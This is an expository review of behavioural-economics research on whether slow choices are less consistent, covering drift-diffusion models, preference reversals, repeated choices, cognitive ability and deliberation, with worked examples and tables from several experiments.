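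In most choices, though, people do not know in advance how much better one option is. If someone is comparing two flats and the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the flats are probably about equally good, and there is little to gain from more thought. Each new piece of evidence also changes the person's estimate less than the earlier ones did. Both are reasons to settle for less evidence as time passes, so the threshold shrinks towards zero.

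Fudenberg and colleagues approximate this falling threshold with a curve of the form 1/(g + ht), where t is the time spent so far. If g and h are both 1, the threshold is 1 at the start, 0.5 after one unit of time and 0.25 after three. With v = s = 1, a person who chooses almost at once has an 88 percent chance of being correct, compared with 73 percent after one unit of time and 62 percent after three. Slower choices are less likely to be correct, even on the same problem, because the person makes them on weaker evidence.

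Slow choices are less accurate because people who happen to get clear evidence stop early, which leaves the unclear cases for later. Waiting does not itself cause the mistakes. If an experimenter forced everyone to continue for a set time, the extra evidence would make them more accurate.

Fudenberg and colleagues' proof that accuracy does not rise with time applies only on average across many problems, and only if the person has accurate expectations about how much options tend to differ. On one particular problem, the best threshold can rise before it falls, and accuracy then rises with it for a while. Times are also hard to compare between different kinds of decision. People should take longer over two houses than over two lunches with the same difference in value, because they start out less certain of what a house is worth to them. And if the cost of time can change in any way during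 a decision, any threshold is optimal under some pattern of costs, so the theory restricts the threshold only when it makes a specific assumption about costs.

The evidence mostly favours falling thresholds. Fudenberg and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 39 hungry people rated 70 foods and then made about 100 choices between pairs of them. They counted a choice as correct if the person picked the food they had rated higher. A falling threshold fitted significantly better than a constant one for 36 of the 39. Average decision times gave weaker evidence. They differed significantly between correct and incorrect choices for only 12 people, all of whom were faster when correct. Most people made few mistakes, which makes a difference hard to detect.

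Duffy and Smith also found that people took longer when they picked the shorter line. In half of the trials, people could say they were indifferent and let the computer pick a line at random. They took longer still when they chose this option. We would expect this if people conclude that two options are nearly equal only after looking for a difference and failing to find one.

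## Whether a person's slow choices are the ones that get reversed

The correlation of 0.41 in the gift-card experiment comes from comparing slow people with fast people. Several other experiments timed every choice, which also makes it possible to compare each person's slow choices with their fast ones. Slow choices are usually less consistent, but the gap is often small, and some analyses don't separate differences among one person's choices from differences between people.

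### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In a typical preference-reversal experiment, people choose between a gamble with a good chance of a moderate prize (the P-bet) and one with a small chance of a large prize (the $-bet). They also state the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. In most experiments, people who choose the P-bet put a higher price on the $-bet 40 to 80 percent of the time. The opposite contradiction, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher, is rarer, at 5 to 30 percent. Researchers call the first kind "predicted" reversals and the second "unpredicted".

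*Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2016) explains both kinds of reversal with two assumptions. The first is that people price gambles imprecisely, so each price is the gamble's value to that person plus a random error. The second is that people overprice the $-bet because a question about money draws their attention to the large prize. In this model, people's choices follow their true values and take longer when those values are close.

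Suppose someone values the P-bet at €7 and the $-bet at €6.50, and their prices are typically off by about €1. Because the values are close, they will choose the P-bet slowly and could easily price the $-bet higher. If the $-bet were worth only €3 to them, they would choose quickly, and their pricing errors would rarely be large enough to contradict the choice. On this account, reversals should be more common among slow choices, even though the choices are right and the errors are in the prices. Overpricing of the $-bet makes most of these reversals the predicted kind, in which the person chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher.

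In the first experiment, 141 students priced 40 gambles, chose one gamble from each of 20 pairs, and then priced all 40 again. For 67 students, the computer drew a random price for one gamble, and they sold it if that price was at least as high as their own. The other 74 played whichever of two randomly drawn gambles they had priced higher, so only the order of their prices mattered.

The researchers compared each person's average time on reversals with their average time on consistent choices of the same type of bet. People took significantly longer over choices that led to predicted reversals, under both payment rules and with either set of prices. The evidence on unpredicted reversals was weaker. These choices took longer than consistent ones when only the order of prices mattered, but not when the computer drew a random price. Few people made unpredicted reversals, and one of these tests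 had only 17 participants.

The second experiment, with 215 people, was designed to remove the overpricing. One group priced the gambles as before. Another ranked them six at a time by how much they would like to play them, and a third ranked them by lowest selling price without stating any prices. Both kinds of ranking cut predicted reversals so sharply that they became rarer than unpredicted ones. The remaining reversals were still slow, as expected if imprecise preferences are enough to make reversals slow.

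The table shows how much longer people took over reversals than over consistent choices of the same type of bet. The percentages are converted from regressions that control for practice, differences between the gambles, and how far apart the person priced or ranked them. The regressions use the prices or ranks that people gave after choosing.

| Valuation task | Predicted reversals | Unpredicted reversals |
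|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: pricing, random price | 9% longer | No significant difference |
| Experiment 1: pricing, only order matters | 12% longer | 18% longer |
| Experiment 2: pricing, random price | 11% longer | No significant difference |
| Experiment 2: ranking by selling price | 17% longer | 21% longer |
| Experiment 2: ranking without prices | 22% longer | 23% longer |

The gaps for predicted reversals were smaller with the prices or ranks people gave before choosing, at 2 to 14 percent, and the two smallest were not significant. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had expected clearer results from the valuations given after the choices, because choosing may help people work out what they prefer.

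A less obvious prediction of their account also held. Because people overprice the $-bet, someone who narrowly chooses it will usually price it higher too, so that close decision counts as consistent. Consistent choices of the $-bet should therefore include more close decisions than consistent choices of the P-bet, and take longer. In the first experiment they took 13 to 17 percent longer. When people ranked the gambles without thinking about prices, there was no significant difference in the regressions.

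In the second experiment, the median choice took 13.4 seconds in the group that priced the gambles and 9.6 seconds in the group that ranked them without prices. Both groups chose from the same pairs, so the difference had little to do with how close the gambles were. The researchers suggest that thinking about prices draws people towards the large prize, and that people then need time to overcome this pull when they choose.

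### Reversals when the same choice comes up again

Preference reversals are only indirect evidence about choice reversals, because they compare a choice with a price. Konovalov and Krajbich had more direct evidence from two experiments in which people faced the same problems twice. In one, 39 people made 138 decisions about gambles, then made them all again. In the other, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later. They saw each of 108 problems twice and had up to three seconds for each choice.

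People initially took longer over choices they later reversed than over those they later repeated. For gambles, the median times were 2.36 seconds for reversed choices and 1.40 seconds for repeated ones. For delayed payments, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. In both experiments, slower choices were still more likely to be reversed after the researchers adjusted for the estimated difference in value between the options.

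They also split each person's choices at that person's own median time, which removes differences in overall speed between people. They then checked how many choices in each half agreed with the preferences they had estimated for that person. A further experiment, in which 30 people divided money between themselves and a stranger, supplied the last two rows:

| Type of choice | Faster half: choices that fit | Slower half: choices that fit |
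|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 89% | 80% |
| Delayed payments | 79% | 71% |
| Sharing money when behind the other person | 94% | 88% |
| Sharing money when ahead of the other person | 96% | 90% |

Slow choices were less consistent in every case, but most of them still fitted the person's preferences.

Response times alone also revealed a fair amount about people's preferences. For delayed payments, the researchers assumed that a sum x paid after D days is worth x/(1 + kD) today, where a higher k means less patience. Someone indifferent between $25 now and $40 in 30 days has a k of 0.02, because 40/(1 + 30 × 0.02) = 25. The researchers took the slowest tenth of each person's choices, calculated the k that would make the person indifferent in each, and averaged these values. The averages had a correlation of 0.71 with estimates of k based on what people actually chose.

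The same method gave correlations of 0.64 for aversion to losses, and 0.44 and 0.56 for two measures of aversion to inequality. A random tenth of the choices predicted almost nothing. The method works because people choose very slowly almost only when they are close to indifferent, while they can choose quickly with either a weak or a strong preference.

Even one response time gave some information about a person's aversion to losses. In a separate experiment, 61 people were first offered an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 turned it down. Of those 44, the people who took longer to refuse tended to be less averse to losses across all 30 of their choices (a correlation of 0.43).

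Imperfect estimates of value may explain why slow choices were more often reversed even after the adjustment for value. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalyses an experiment in which 30 people stated what they would pay for each of 60 snacks and then chose between pairs of them. The reanalysis found that the snacks' values shifted during the session. Two snacks that a person initially priced far apart may therefore have been close in value when the person chose between them.

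Konovalov and Krajbich suggest another reason. Someone may start out leaning towards the safe option, and so need more evidence, and more time, to choose the risky one. That person's slow choices would then tend to go against their usual preference.

Practice can also affect the link between slow choices and reversals. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) found in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* that people choose between gambles more consistently as they repeat the choices. If people also speed up, their early choices will be both slower and less consistent, even if those choices are no harder. Konovalov and Krajbich predicted reversals using only the response time from the first showing, which reduces this problem.

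### Moral choices repeated over two weeks

The choices so far were about money or snacks, and most took only a few seconds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the repetition less obvious.

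The researchers analysed 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second, after excluding those who gave fewer than 300 responses. For each pair of patients, they measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they usually chose. In the second study, stability was above 99 percent on the three uncontroversial repeated pairs and 86 to 88 percent on the three controversial ones.

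The study contains three analyses of response times, and each tests something different.

The first test examined whether people change their answers because they rush. It compared the stability of all responses with that of responses that took at least 3, 6 or 9 seconds. In the second study, stability was 93.1, 93.0, 92.8 and 92.1 percent respectively, and the differences were not significant in either study. These results give no sign that rushing caused the changes. But the groups overlap, since a ten-second response belongs to all four, and the test could easily miss a modest effect as a result.

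The second analysis was exploratory and used only the controversial pairs from the second study. It compared responses that matched a person's usual answer with responses that departed from it:

| Controversial pair | Usual answer: mean time | Departure from it: mean time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Second | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Third | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

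All three differences were highly significant, and on every pair the median response time was 6 seconds for usual answers and 8 seconds for departures. However, the analysis pooled responses from different people, and those who often changed their answers supplied most of the departures. If these people were also slow in general, departures would look slow even if nobody slowed down when making one.

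This effect can be large. Suppose one person always takes 6 seconds and departs from their usual answer once in 20 responses, while another always takes 12 seconds and departs 8 times in 20. Across both people, the nine departures average 11.3 seconds and the 31 usual answers 8.3 seconds. This 3-second gap is about as large as those in the table, although neither person's speed changes.

The third analysis, also exploratory, correlated each person's average time on a controversial pair with their stability on that pair. In the second study the correlation was −0.16 (p = 0.05), so people who took longer over a pair were slightly less stable on it. In the first study there was no significant correlation. The analysis mixes differences between people with differences in how hard each person found each pair, and it does not compare a person's slow responses with their fast ones. The correlation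 of −0.16 accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in stability, and it may be less certain than its p-value suggests because the 156 data points came from only 52 people.

How evenly matched a participant found the two patients was a better predictor of stability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, then calculated the difference between the two patients' total scores. On the controversial pairs, this difference had a correlation of 0.43 with stability. The correlation may be somewhat inflated because they estimated the weights from all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs.

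The second study also asked people to confirm each choice or go back. They went back less than 2 percent of the time on every repeated pair, including the controversial ones, so immediate regret was rare. They may still have wavered before they clicked.

### Cases where the right answer or the likely cause is known

When people choose between gambles or patients, an analyst has to infer which choices were mistakes, but the line-length experiment always had a right answer. Duffy and Smith found that wrong answers were still slower than right ones after accounting for each person's usual speed and the difference in length between the lines. This is good evidence that a person's slower choices are less reliable than their faster ones, even when difficulty is measured exactly.

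In the same experiment, people became less accurate as the session went on, while their wrong answers and reports of indifference became quicker. In Spicer and colleagues' research, by contrast, later choices were more consistent. An analysis that ignores when people made each choice could therefore make slow choices look better or worse than they are.

People were also inconsistent about saying they were indifferent. Each pair appeared five times with an option to say so. A person chose that option at least once for a pair in 518 cases, and chose it all five times in only three of those cases.

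*Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (Enkavi, Weber and colleagues, 2017) examined damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, as a possible cause of inconsistent choices. The study compared 31 people with epilepsy and hippocampal damage, 30 people whose epilepsy originated elsewhere in the brain, and 30 healthy people. Each participant chose once between every pair of 20 candy bars, making 190 choices. The researchers then counted how many of the 1,140 possible sets of three bars produced a choice cycle.

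Cycles made up 6.1 percent of the sets for people with hippocampal damage, compared with 3.4 percent for the other patients and 2.8 percent for the healthy group. Random choice would give 25 percent. Among 16 of the patients with brain scans, those with more damage tended to have more cycles (a correlation of 0.68). When participants picked the larger of two numbers instead, cycles averaged 1 percent or less in all three groups.

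The researchers checked whether the patients had chosen carelessly. In all three groups, slower choices were more likely to belong to a cycle, which suggests that haste was not the cause. It is hard to tell which decisions account for this link, because each choice belongs to 18 sets of three and a cycle does not show which of its three choices caused it. Choices between options of similar value would produce the same pattern, because they take longer and are more likely to end up in cycles.

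The group with hippocampal damage was also slower on average. As in the gift-card experiment, slower people chose less consistently, but here memory damage is a plausible cause. If people draw on memories of eating a candy bar to judge what it is worth to them, such damage would leave them with poorer evidence and so a lower drift rate.

Enkavi and colleagues acknowledge that the number task was much easier than choosing candy bars. The patients may therefore have had trouble with difficult decisions in general, rather than specifically with working out what they liked.

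### From slow choices to slow people

A person's ability and usual caution hardly change during a session, so the link between their slow choices and their inconsistent ones mostly reflects how hard each decision was. This link cannot explain why some people are slower and less consistent than others.

Slowness is also only partly a stable trait. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), people's response times in two tasks correlated at about 0.25, so someone who was slow in one task was only a little more likely than average to be slow in the other.

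Slow people may simply face more close decisions. Gerasimou gave everyone the same 50 menus, but a menu can be harder for one person than for another. A keen coffee drinker who dislikes grocery shopping will find many of the choices easy, while someone who likes all the gift cards about equally will find nearly all of them hard.

The drift-diffusion model implies that if two people had the same ability and caution, the one with weaker preferences would be both slower and less consistent. Slowness and inconsistency would therefore be strongly linked in a group of people who differed in the strength of their preferences but not in ability or in how prone they were to second thoughts.

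Konovalov and Krajbich describe the opposite risk. Anne and Bob both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today, but Anne takes 5 seconds and Bob takes 10. Anne may be faster just because she is younger or cleverer, or because she uses a simple rule while Bob deliberates, even though her speed naturally suggests a stronger preference for waiting.

Some researchers have made a similar mistake about whole groups of choices by treating fast choices as intuitive and slow ones as deliberate. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* cites work by Krajbich and others showing that such conclusions often fail once analysts account for how easy the options are to tell apart.

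To compare people fairly, an analyst needs to use decisions in which the options are equally close in value for each person. One way is to estimate a person's values from half of their choices, then examine speed and consistency in the other half. Using the same choices for both steps can mislead, because a choice that conflicts with the others pulls the estimated values closer together. Inconsistent choices can then appear to come from close decisions even when the person chose at random.

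If slower people are still less consistent when pairs of options are equally close in value, weak preferences cannot fully explain their inconsistency. If the difference in consistency disappears, the cause could still be poor skill at comparing options, because erratic choices make a person's estimated values look closer together than they really are.

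## Cognitive ability as the common cause

To test whether cognitive ability explains why slower people are less consistent, experimenters have to measure ability, response time and consistency in the same people. Dohmen and Gerasimou measured all three in their lottery experiment, in which 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn chose from each of 15 menus five times.

### How the lottery experiment worked

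The options were seven lotteries, each with three possible prizes between €0 and €24. (Participants in St Andrews received the same amounts in pounds.) Nine of the menus had two lotteries, four had three and two had four. Some choices were much harder than others:

| Menu | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% nothing, 60% €10, 30% €20 | 20% nothing, 50% €10, 30% €20 |
| Hard | 62.5% nothing, 15% €10, 22.5% €20 | 62.5% nothing, 20% €9, 17.5% €24 |

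On the easy menu, the first lottery is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. On the hard menu, both lotteries pay €6 on average and have the same chance of paying nothing. The second has a larger top prize but a smaller chance of paying it, and the percentages are awkward to compare.

Everyone saw the 15 menus in the same order at the beginning and again at the end. In between, each menu appeared three times, in random order. Participants received no feedback. For each decision, they could choose a lottery or select "I'm not choosing now". After the session, a random draw picked one of the 75 decisions, and the participant played the lottery they had chosen. If they had not chosen one, they had to do so then, without any new information, and lost 50 cents.

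After their last choice, participants took a 16-question ability test. It had four questions each on verbal reasoning, letter and number series, rotating three-dimensional shapes, and completing visual patterns.

### What changed with practice

People became faster and more consistent in every round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response time (seconds) | 20.7 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
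| People whose choices all fit one strict ranking | 34% | 42% | 46.5% | 52% | 57.5% |
| Average Houtman-Maks score (out of 15 menus) | 1.45 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| People who deferred at least once | 16% | 15% | 15% | 15.5% | 15% |

In the second and third rows, a deferral counts as a departure from the ranking. If we ignore deferrals, the share of fully consistent people rises from 39 to 68.5 percent.

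The ability explanation predicts this improvement, but people might also have formed preferences as they went along, or just remembered their earlier answers. In the latest version of *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) write that people "converged" to consistent choices, which fits all three explanations. They had previously written that people "learned" to make consistent choices.

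At the end of the experiment, participants again saw each pair of lotteries on which their first and last choices had differed, and said which lottery they now preferred. They were not shown which one they had chosen when. In 71 percent of the 494 cases they picked their last choice, in 25.5 percent their first, and in 3.5 percent they said they did not know. Of the 15 people who had reversed their choice on the easy menu, 13 picked their last choice. Many of the reversals therefore look like corrections, although people may also have remembered their most recent answers best.

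### How strongly ability predicted consistency

To measure each person's consistency over the whole session, Dohmen and Gerasimou combined the five answers to each menu. If someone had chosen two different lotteries from the same menu, they treated these as tied. They then calculated a Houtman-Maks score for the 15 combined menus and compared it with the ability scores:

| Test questions | Correlation with Houtman-Maks score | p-value |
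|---|---|---|
| All 16 | −0.12 | 0.038 |
| Verbal reasoning | −0.17 | 0.002 |
| Letter and number series | −0.11 | 0.044 |
| Three-dimensional rotation | −0.04 | 0.524 |
| Visual patterns | −0.04 | 0.454 |

People with higher cognitive ability were only slightly more consistent. Even verbal reasoning, which had a correlation of −0.17 with inconsistency, explained less than 3 percent of the variation in it.

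The test may understate the role of ability. People answered about 90 percent of the verbal questions correctly, so four such questions could not separate good reasoners from excellent ones. Participants in the first St Andrews sessions also did not receive the instructions for the rotation questions, which may have weakened the correlation for those questions.

Verbal reasoning looks more important when we consider each round separately. One more correct verbal reasoning answer out of four raised the chance of being fully consistent in a round by about 12 percentage points, holding the other test scores, round, gender and field of study fixed.

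People who did better on verbal reasoning also decided faster. After similar adjustments, plus one for the menu, each additional correct verbal answer was associated with about 1.1 seconds less time per decision. None of the other three parts of the test predicted response time. Some of this difference in speed may just be due to faster reading.

Ability also helped predict who improved. Of the people who started out inconsistent, Dohmen and Gerasimou compared 78 who were fully consistent in the last round with 117 who were still inconsistent. Those who improved had answered an average of 10.1 of the 16 questions correctly, against 9.3 for the others. The gap was clearest on the series and rotation questions combined, at 4.9 against 4.2 out of eight. People who were consistent from the first round, or throughout once ties were allowed, stood out instead on verbal reasoning, averaging 3.7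 correct answers out of four against 3.5 for everyone else.

These differences are small. Dohmen and Gerasimou made 32 such comparisons, many using overlapping sets of questions, and describe the analysis as exploratory.

### Who deferred, and how quickly

Practice had almost no effect on deferral. In each round, about 15 to 16 percent of people deferred at least once, and over the whole session 27 percent did. Of the 486 deferrals, 192 were on the hard menu in the first table, compared with 59 on the menu with the next most. Twenty people deferred on the hard menu all five times.

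People may have deferred on the hard menu because they could not rank the lotteries. But this menu also had the most complicated percentages and the lowest average payout, so some may have decided that working out the answer was not worth the effort.

In the first round, people took 21.6 seconds on average to defer and 20.6 seconds to choose a lottery. By the last round, deferring took 5.6 seconds and choosing took 8.2. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that people first spent time discovering which menus they found hard, then recognised and skipped them. People with higher cognitive ability saved more time by deferring.

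A person can therefore go from responding slowly to responding quickly without ever settling the choice. If the experiment had recorded only the last round, these quick deferrals might have seemed to show that people found the menus easy.

### Whether ability can account for the whole link

If ability were the only reason why slower people are less consistent, the partial correlation between slowness and inconsistency, with ability held fixed, would be zero. Let T be average response time and S the Houtman-Maks score, as before, and let A be ability. Setting the top line of the partial correlation formula to zero gives:

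r(T, S) = r(T, A) × r(A, S)

For verbal reasoning, r(A, S) is −0.17. The strongest possible r(T, A) is −1, which would mean that abler people were always faster. Ability would then produce a correlation of only 0.17 between slowness and inconsistency, compared with 0.41 in the gift-card data. If r(T, A) were −0.3, ability would produce a correlation of just 0.05.

Ability could produce the correlation of 0.41 by itself only if it were strongly and negatively correlated with both slowness and inconsistency. If those two correlations were equal, each would have to be about −0.64.

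Chance could account for some of the gap. With samples of this size, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 0.06 to 0.28 for the link between verbal reasoning and consistency, and 0.26 to 0.54 for the link between slowness and inconsistency. The intervals barely overlap, and even if both true values lay in the overlap, ability could explain the link between slowness and inconsistency only if it were almost perfectly correlated with speed.

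### How much unreliable scores could change the answer

The calculation treats every score as exact. In practice, a person's score partly reflects luck and passing circumstances, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person got the same score every time they took a test, its reliability would be 1.

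Consistency scores are often unreliable. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) examined eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. In one of their own experiments, 148 people made hypothetical decisions about dividing money between themselves and their best friend. The exchange rate varied, so giving up £1 might give the friend more or less than £1. Participants made 40 decisions in each of three formats (a diagram, a slider and a list of possible divisions), then repeated all three.

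The reliability of the Houtman-Maks score was 0.51 with the diagram, 0.64 with the list and 0.34 with the slider. Researchers usually call reliability below 0.5 poor and from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate. Agreement between the formats was lower, at about 0.3, so someone who was unusually consistent with the slider might not be with the diagram. When 97 of the participants returned five months later, reliability across the two occasions was 0.53. In four published datasets, reliability ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

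Random mistakes do not seem to be the main reason, because letting people revise some of their choices did not improve the scores or make them more reliable. Nitsch and colleagues tentatively conclude that most people were so consistent that there was little difference between them to measure.

However, unreliable consistency scores do not make the ability explanation more plausible, because they weaken the link between consistency and response time as well as the link between consistency and ability. If the scores are equally reliable in the gift-card and lottery experiments, the two effects cancel out, and only the unreliability of the ability test raises the ceiling of 0.17.

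The scores may not be equally reliable, though. The gift-card experiment had 50 menus and Houtman-Maks scores from 0 to 28, while the lottery scores cover only 15 combined menus and a quarter of the people scored 0. The gift-card scores may therefore be better at telling people apart. Assuming that average response times are fully reliable, the highest correlation that ability could produce in the gift-card data is:

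0.17 × √(gift-card reliability / (lottery reliability × ability-test reliability))

The reliabilities in this table are illustrative, since neither experiment measured them:

| Ability test | Lottery score | Gift-card score | Highest possible correlation | If ability and speed truly correlate at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
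| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Cognitive ability produces a correlation of 0.41 only in the last row, and only if it completely determines speed. With a more realistic link to speed, it explains at most half of the gift-card correlation.

Lotteries also involve probabilities, while gift cards require almost no arithmetic, so we might expect ability to matter less for gift cards. Using the lottery figure would then favour the ability explanation. But the lottery experiment let people defer and combined their answers over five rounds, which may have hidden some inconsistency among less able people. Both experiments recruited at universities, where ability varies less than in the general population. This may weaken the role of ability in both, but it does not explain why one correlation is so much larger than the other.

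The tests also cover only some kinds of ability. If skill at judging one's own tastes makes people both fast and consistent, that skill could explain the whole link between slow and inconsistent choices, even if intelligence tests don't measure it.

Dohmen and Gerasimou's regressions avoid the problem of comparing two samples. With all four ability scores held fixed, people whose choices fit a ranking were still about 1.8 seconds faster per decision. Those who also met the stricter requirements of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice between lotteries, were another 1.3 seconds faster. If the ability scores captured everything that mattered, these gaps should have disappeared. The scores are imprecise, so holding them fixed removes only part of the influence of ability, but the result still counts against ability as the whole explanation.

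In the same data, speed and consistency do not always go together. Women were about 1.4 seconds faster than men after similar adjustments, but around 10 percentage points less likely to be fully consistent in a round.

### Ability and consistency in other experiments

Other researchers have found that people with higher cognitive ability choose somewhat more consistently. Drichoutis and Nayga (2017), in *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, gave 178 students in Athens a nine-question version of Raven's test, in which people complete visual patterns. The students also made 60 decisions about dividing points between two accounts, knowing that only one account, drawn at random, would pay out. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 0.9 fewer choices that had to be dropped to make the rest consistent.

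The total time a student spent on these decisions did not predict consistency after controlling for ability, as we would expect if ability were the common cause. But slower students may not have been less consistent in this task even without controlling for ability, in which case there was no link to explain.

In a 2018 draft of the paper, Drichoutis and Nayga cite similar evidence from Choi and colleagues (2014), who found that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more consistent. An abstract for a talk by the economist Shachar Kariv (Collegio Carlo Alberto, 2011) describes a large field experiment in which people with more education or higher incomes were more consistent, and older people were less consistent. If older people also take longer to decide, age could be another common cause in the general population, though it is unlikely to matter much among students.

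These are all correlations, and abler people may differ in other ways, such as how much effort they make. Drichoutis and Nayga designed their experiment mainly to change people's mental capacity directly. Before each decision, students saw a number on the screen for four seconds and had to remember it until they had decided. One group saw eight-digit numbers and the other saw single digits.

Remembering the longer numbers made it harder to think. Students given those numbers solved 39 percent of multiplication problems correctly, compared with 56 percent in the other group. But the two groups were almost equally consistent when dividing the points. On average, 8.3 of 60 choices had to be dropped for students with the longer numbers, compared with 8.0 for the others.

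Drichoutis and Nayga argue that their sample was large enough to detect even small effects. But their calculation assumed a typical spread in scores of 2 to 2.4 choices, based on an earlier experiment, and the actual spread was about 6. The confidence interval for the effect runs from about two choices worse to two choices better. The study could therefore have missed an effect as large as the difference between students whose scores on Raven's test differ by two questions.

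The students could also take as long as they liked over each decision, which may have helped them cope. Those who had to remember eight-digit numbers recalled them correctly only 37 percent of the time after dividing the points, so some may have given up on the numbers to concentrate on the choice.

Still, the result does not depend on one experiment. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) report two experiments, and neither found an effect on consistency. Their 2018 draft describes work by Castillo and colleagues (2017), who tested people at times of day when they were likely to be sleepy and found them just as consistent as others. *Cortisol meets GARP* reports two experiments in which physical stress did not make people less consistent either. If anything, they were more consistent immediately afterwards. In an experiment by Dominiak and Duersch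 (2024), a memory task changed some choices between risky options but did not stop people from preferring more money to less.

The experiments suggest that people can choose consistently without their full working memory, so a small working memory is probably not the main reason some people are inconsistent. However, a temporary burden on memory differs from low ability, because someone who is distracted for an hour still has their habits and knowledge, and may rely on a familiar rule.

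Some inconsistency may not come from mistakes. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) asked people which principles of choice they accepted and which gambles they preferred, then let them revise conflicting answers. Of the violations that could be clearly interpreted, about 70 percent were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes. The proportions could differ for reversals between gift cards, but greater cognitive ability would not stop people from breaking a principle they reject.

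### When slower people make fewer mistakes

In some tasks, less able people are likely to be fast rather than slow, because a wrong answer comes to mind at once.

A teaching website hosted at Tel Aviv University has timed thousands of students on problems of this kind. In one, students count how many times the letter F appears in a short text. The answer is six, but many people skip the F in "of" and count only three. Of 5,324 students, 37 percent answered correctly. Those who answered three typically took 11 seconds less than those who answered six.

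Another problem describes a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asks which of three sequences is most likely to appear somewhere in 20 rolls. Most students chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, probably because it has more greens. But the longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it cannot be more likely to appear. Among the slowest quarter of students, 47 percent chose correctly, compared with 26 percent of the fastest quarter.

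The drift-diffusion model can represent a tempting answer as a head start in the wrong direction. If the total evidence starts at x₀ instead of zero, the chance of reaching the correct threshold is:

P = (1 − exp(−2v(a + x₀)/s²)) / (1 − exp(−4va/s²))

Suppose the temptation puts the total at −0.8, after which the evidence favours the right answer with v = s = 1. For comparison, take two close options with no head start and v = 0.2. A more cautious person, with a higher threshold, gets these results:

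| Problem | Less cautious (a = 1) | More cautious (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answer | 34% correct, mean time 0.47 | 91% correct, mean time 2.44 |
| Close options | 60% choose the better one, mean time 0.99 | 69% choose the better one, mean time 3.80 |

On the problem with a tempting wrong answer, a less cautious person usually settles on that answer before much evidence has built up against it. Being more careful takes somewhat longer but prevents most of these mistakes. So if people differ mainly in how careful they are, the slower ones will do better on this problem.

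Extra caution helps much less when the options are close, so differences in skill or strength of preference can easily outweigh its effect, and slower people will be less consistent. The gift-card menus had no tempting wrong answer, so they are more like choices between close options.

The website's data include an example of this too. In a questionnaire with 36 questions, 729 students, most of them postgraduates in economics, compared nine holiday packages that differed in destination, price, accommodation and food. Only 12 percent gave fully transitive answers. Students with no more than three violations of transitivity typically finished 90 seconds sooner than the rest, a difference of about 2.5 seconds per question.

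The most consistent students do not seem to have been exceptionally good at weighing the packages. Of the 84 whose answers were fully transitive, 48 apparently decided on one feature first, most often the destination, and four said they were indifferent every time. Someone who always prefers Paris to Rome, and looks at the price only when the destination is the same, can answer quickly and never contradict themselves. A student who tries to balance all four features has a harder task and may be slower and less consistent, even if they are just as able.

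## Second-guessing: whether more deliberation makes choices less consistent

Second-guessing means reopening a comparison after reaching an answer. A student comparing holiday packages might settle on Paris, then think about the price and start the comparison again. A cautious student also takes longer, but because they want more evidence before they settle on anything. Caution should make choices more consistent, because requiring more evidence leaves less to chance. Second-guessing could make choices more or less consistent, since a second look can correct a mistake or overturn a good answer.

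### How second thoughts could cause reversals

Second thoughts make choices least consistent when different reasons come to mind each time. Suppose flat A is 2 points better than flat B on price, and B is 1.5 points better on location. A renter who weights price and location equally prefers A, by 1 point to 0.75. If a friend's complaint about commuting leads the renter to raise the weight on location to 60 percent, the renter prefers B, by 0.9 points to 0.8.

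Shifting weights can also produce a cycle. If A is the cheapest of three flats, B has the best location and C is the largest, a person might choose A over B on price, B over C on location, and C over A on size. Each reason is sensible, but no ranking of the flats fits all three choices.

In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) argue that deliberation makes the weights people give to different attributes unstable as well as poor. Poor weights alone would not cause reversals. In their example, someone who judges flats only by the number of sockets in the kitchen will give the same answer every time, as long as they count correctly.

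In the drift-diffusion model, unstable weights mean that the drift changes from one showing of a pair to the next. Thinking for longer averages out the noise within a decision, but it cannot correct a drift that points the wrong way. Compare two people whose drift averages 0.5, with s = 1:

- The first has steady weights and a low threshold (a = 1). This person reverses 39 percent of repeated choices.
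- The second has a drift that varies between showings with a standard deviation of 1. This person reverses at least 43 percent, however high the threshold.

The second person could therefore be much slower and still less consistent.

### Asking people to deliberate

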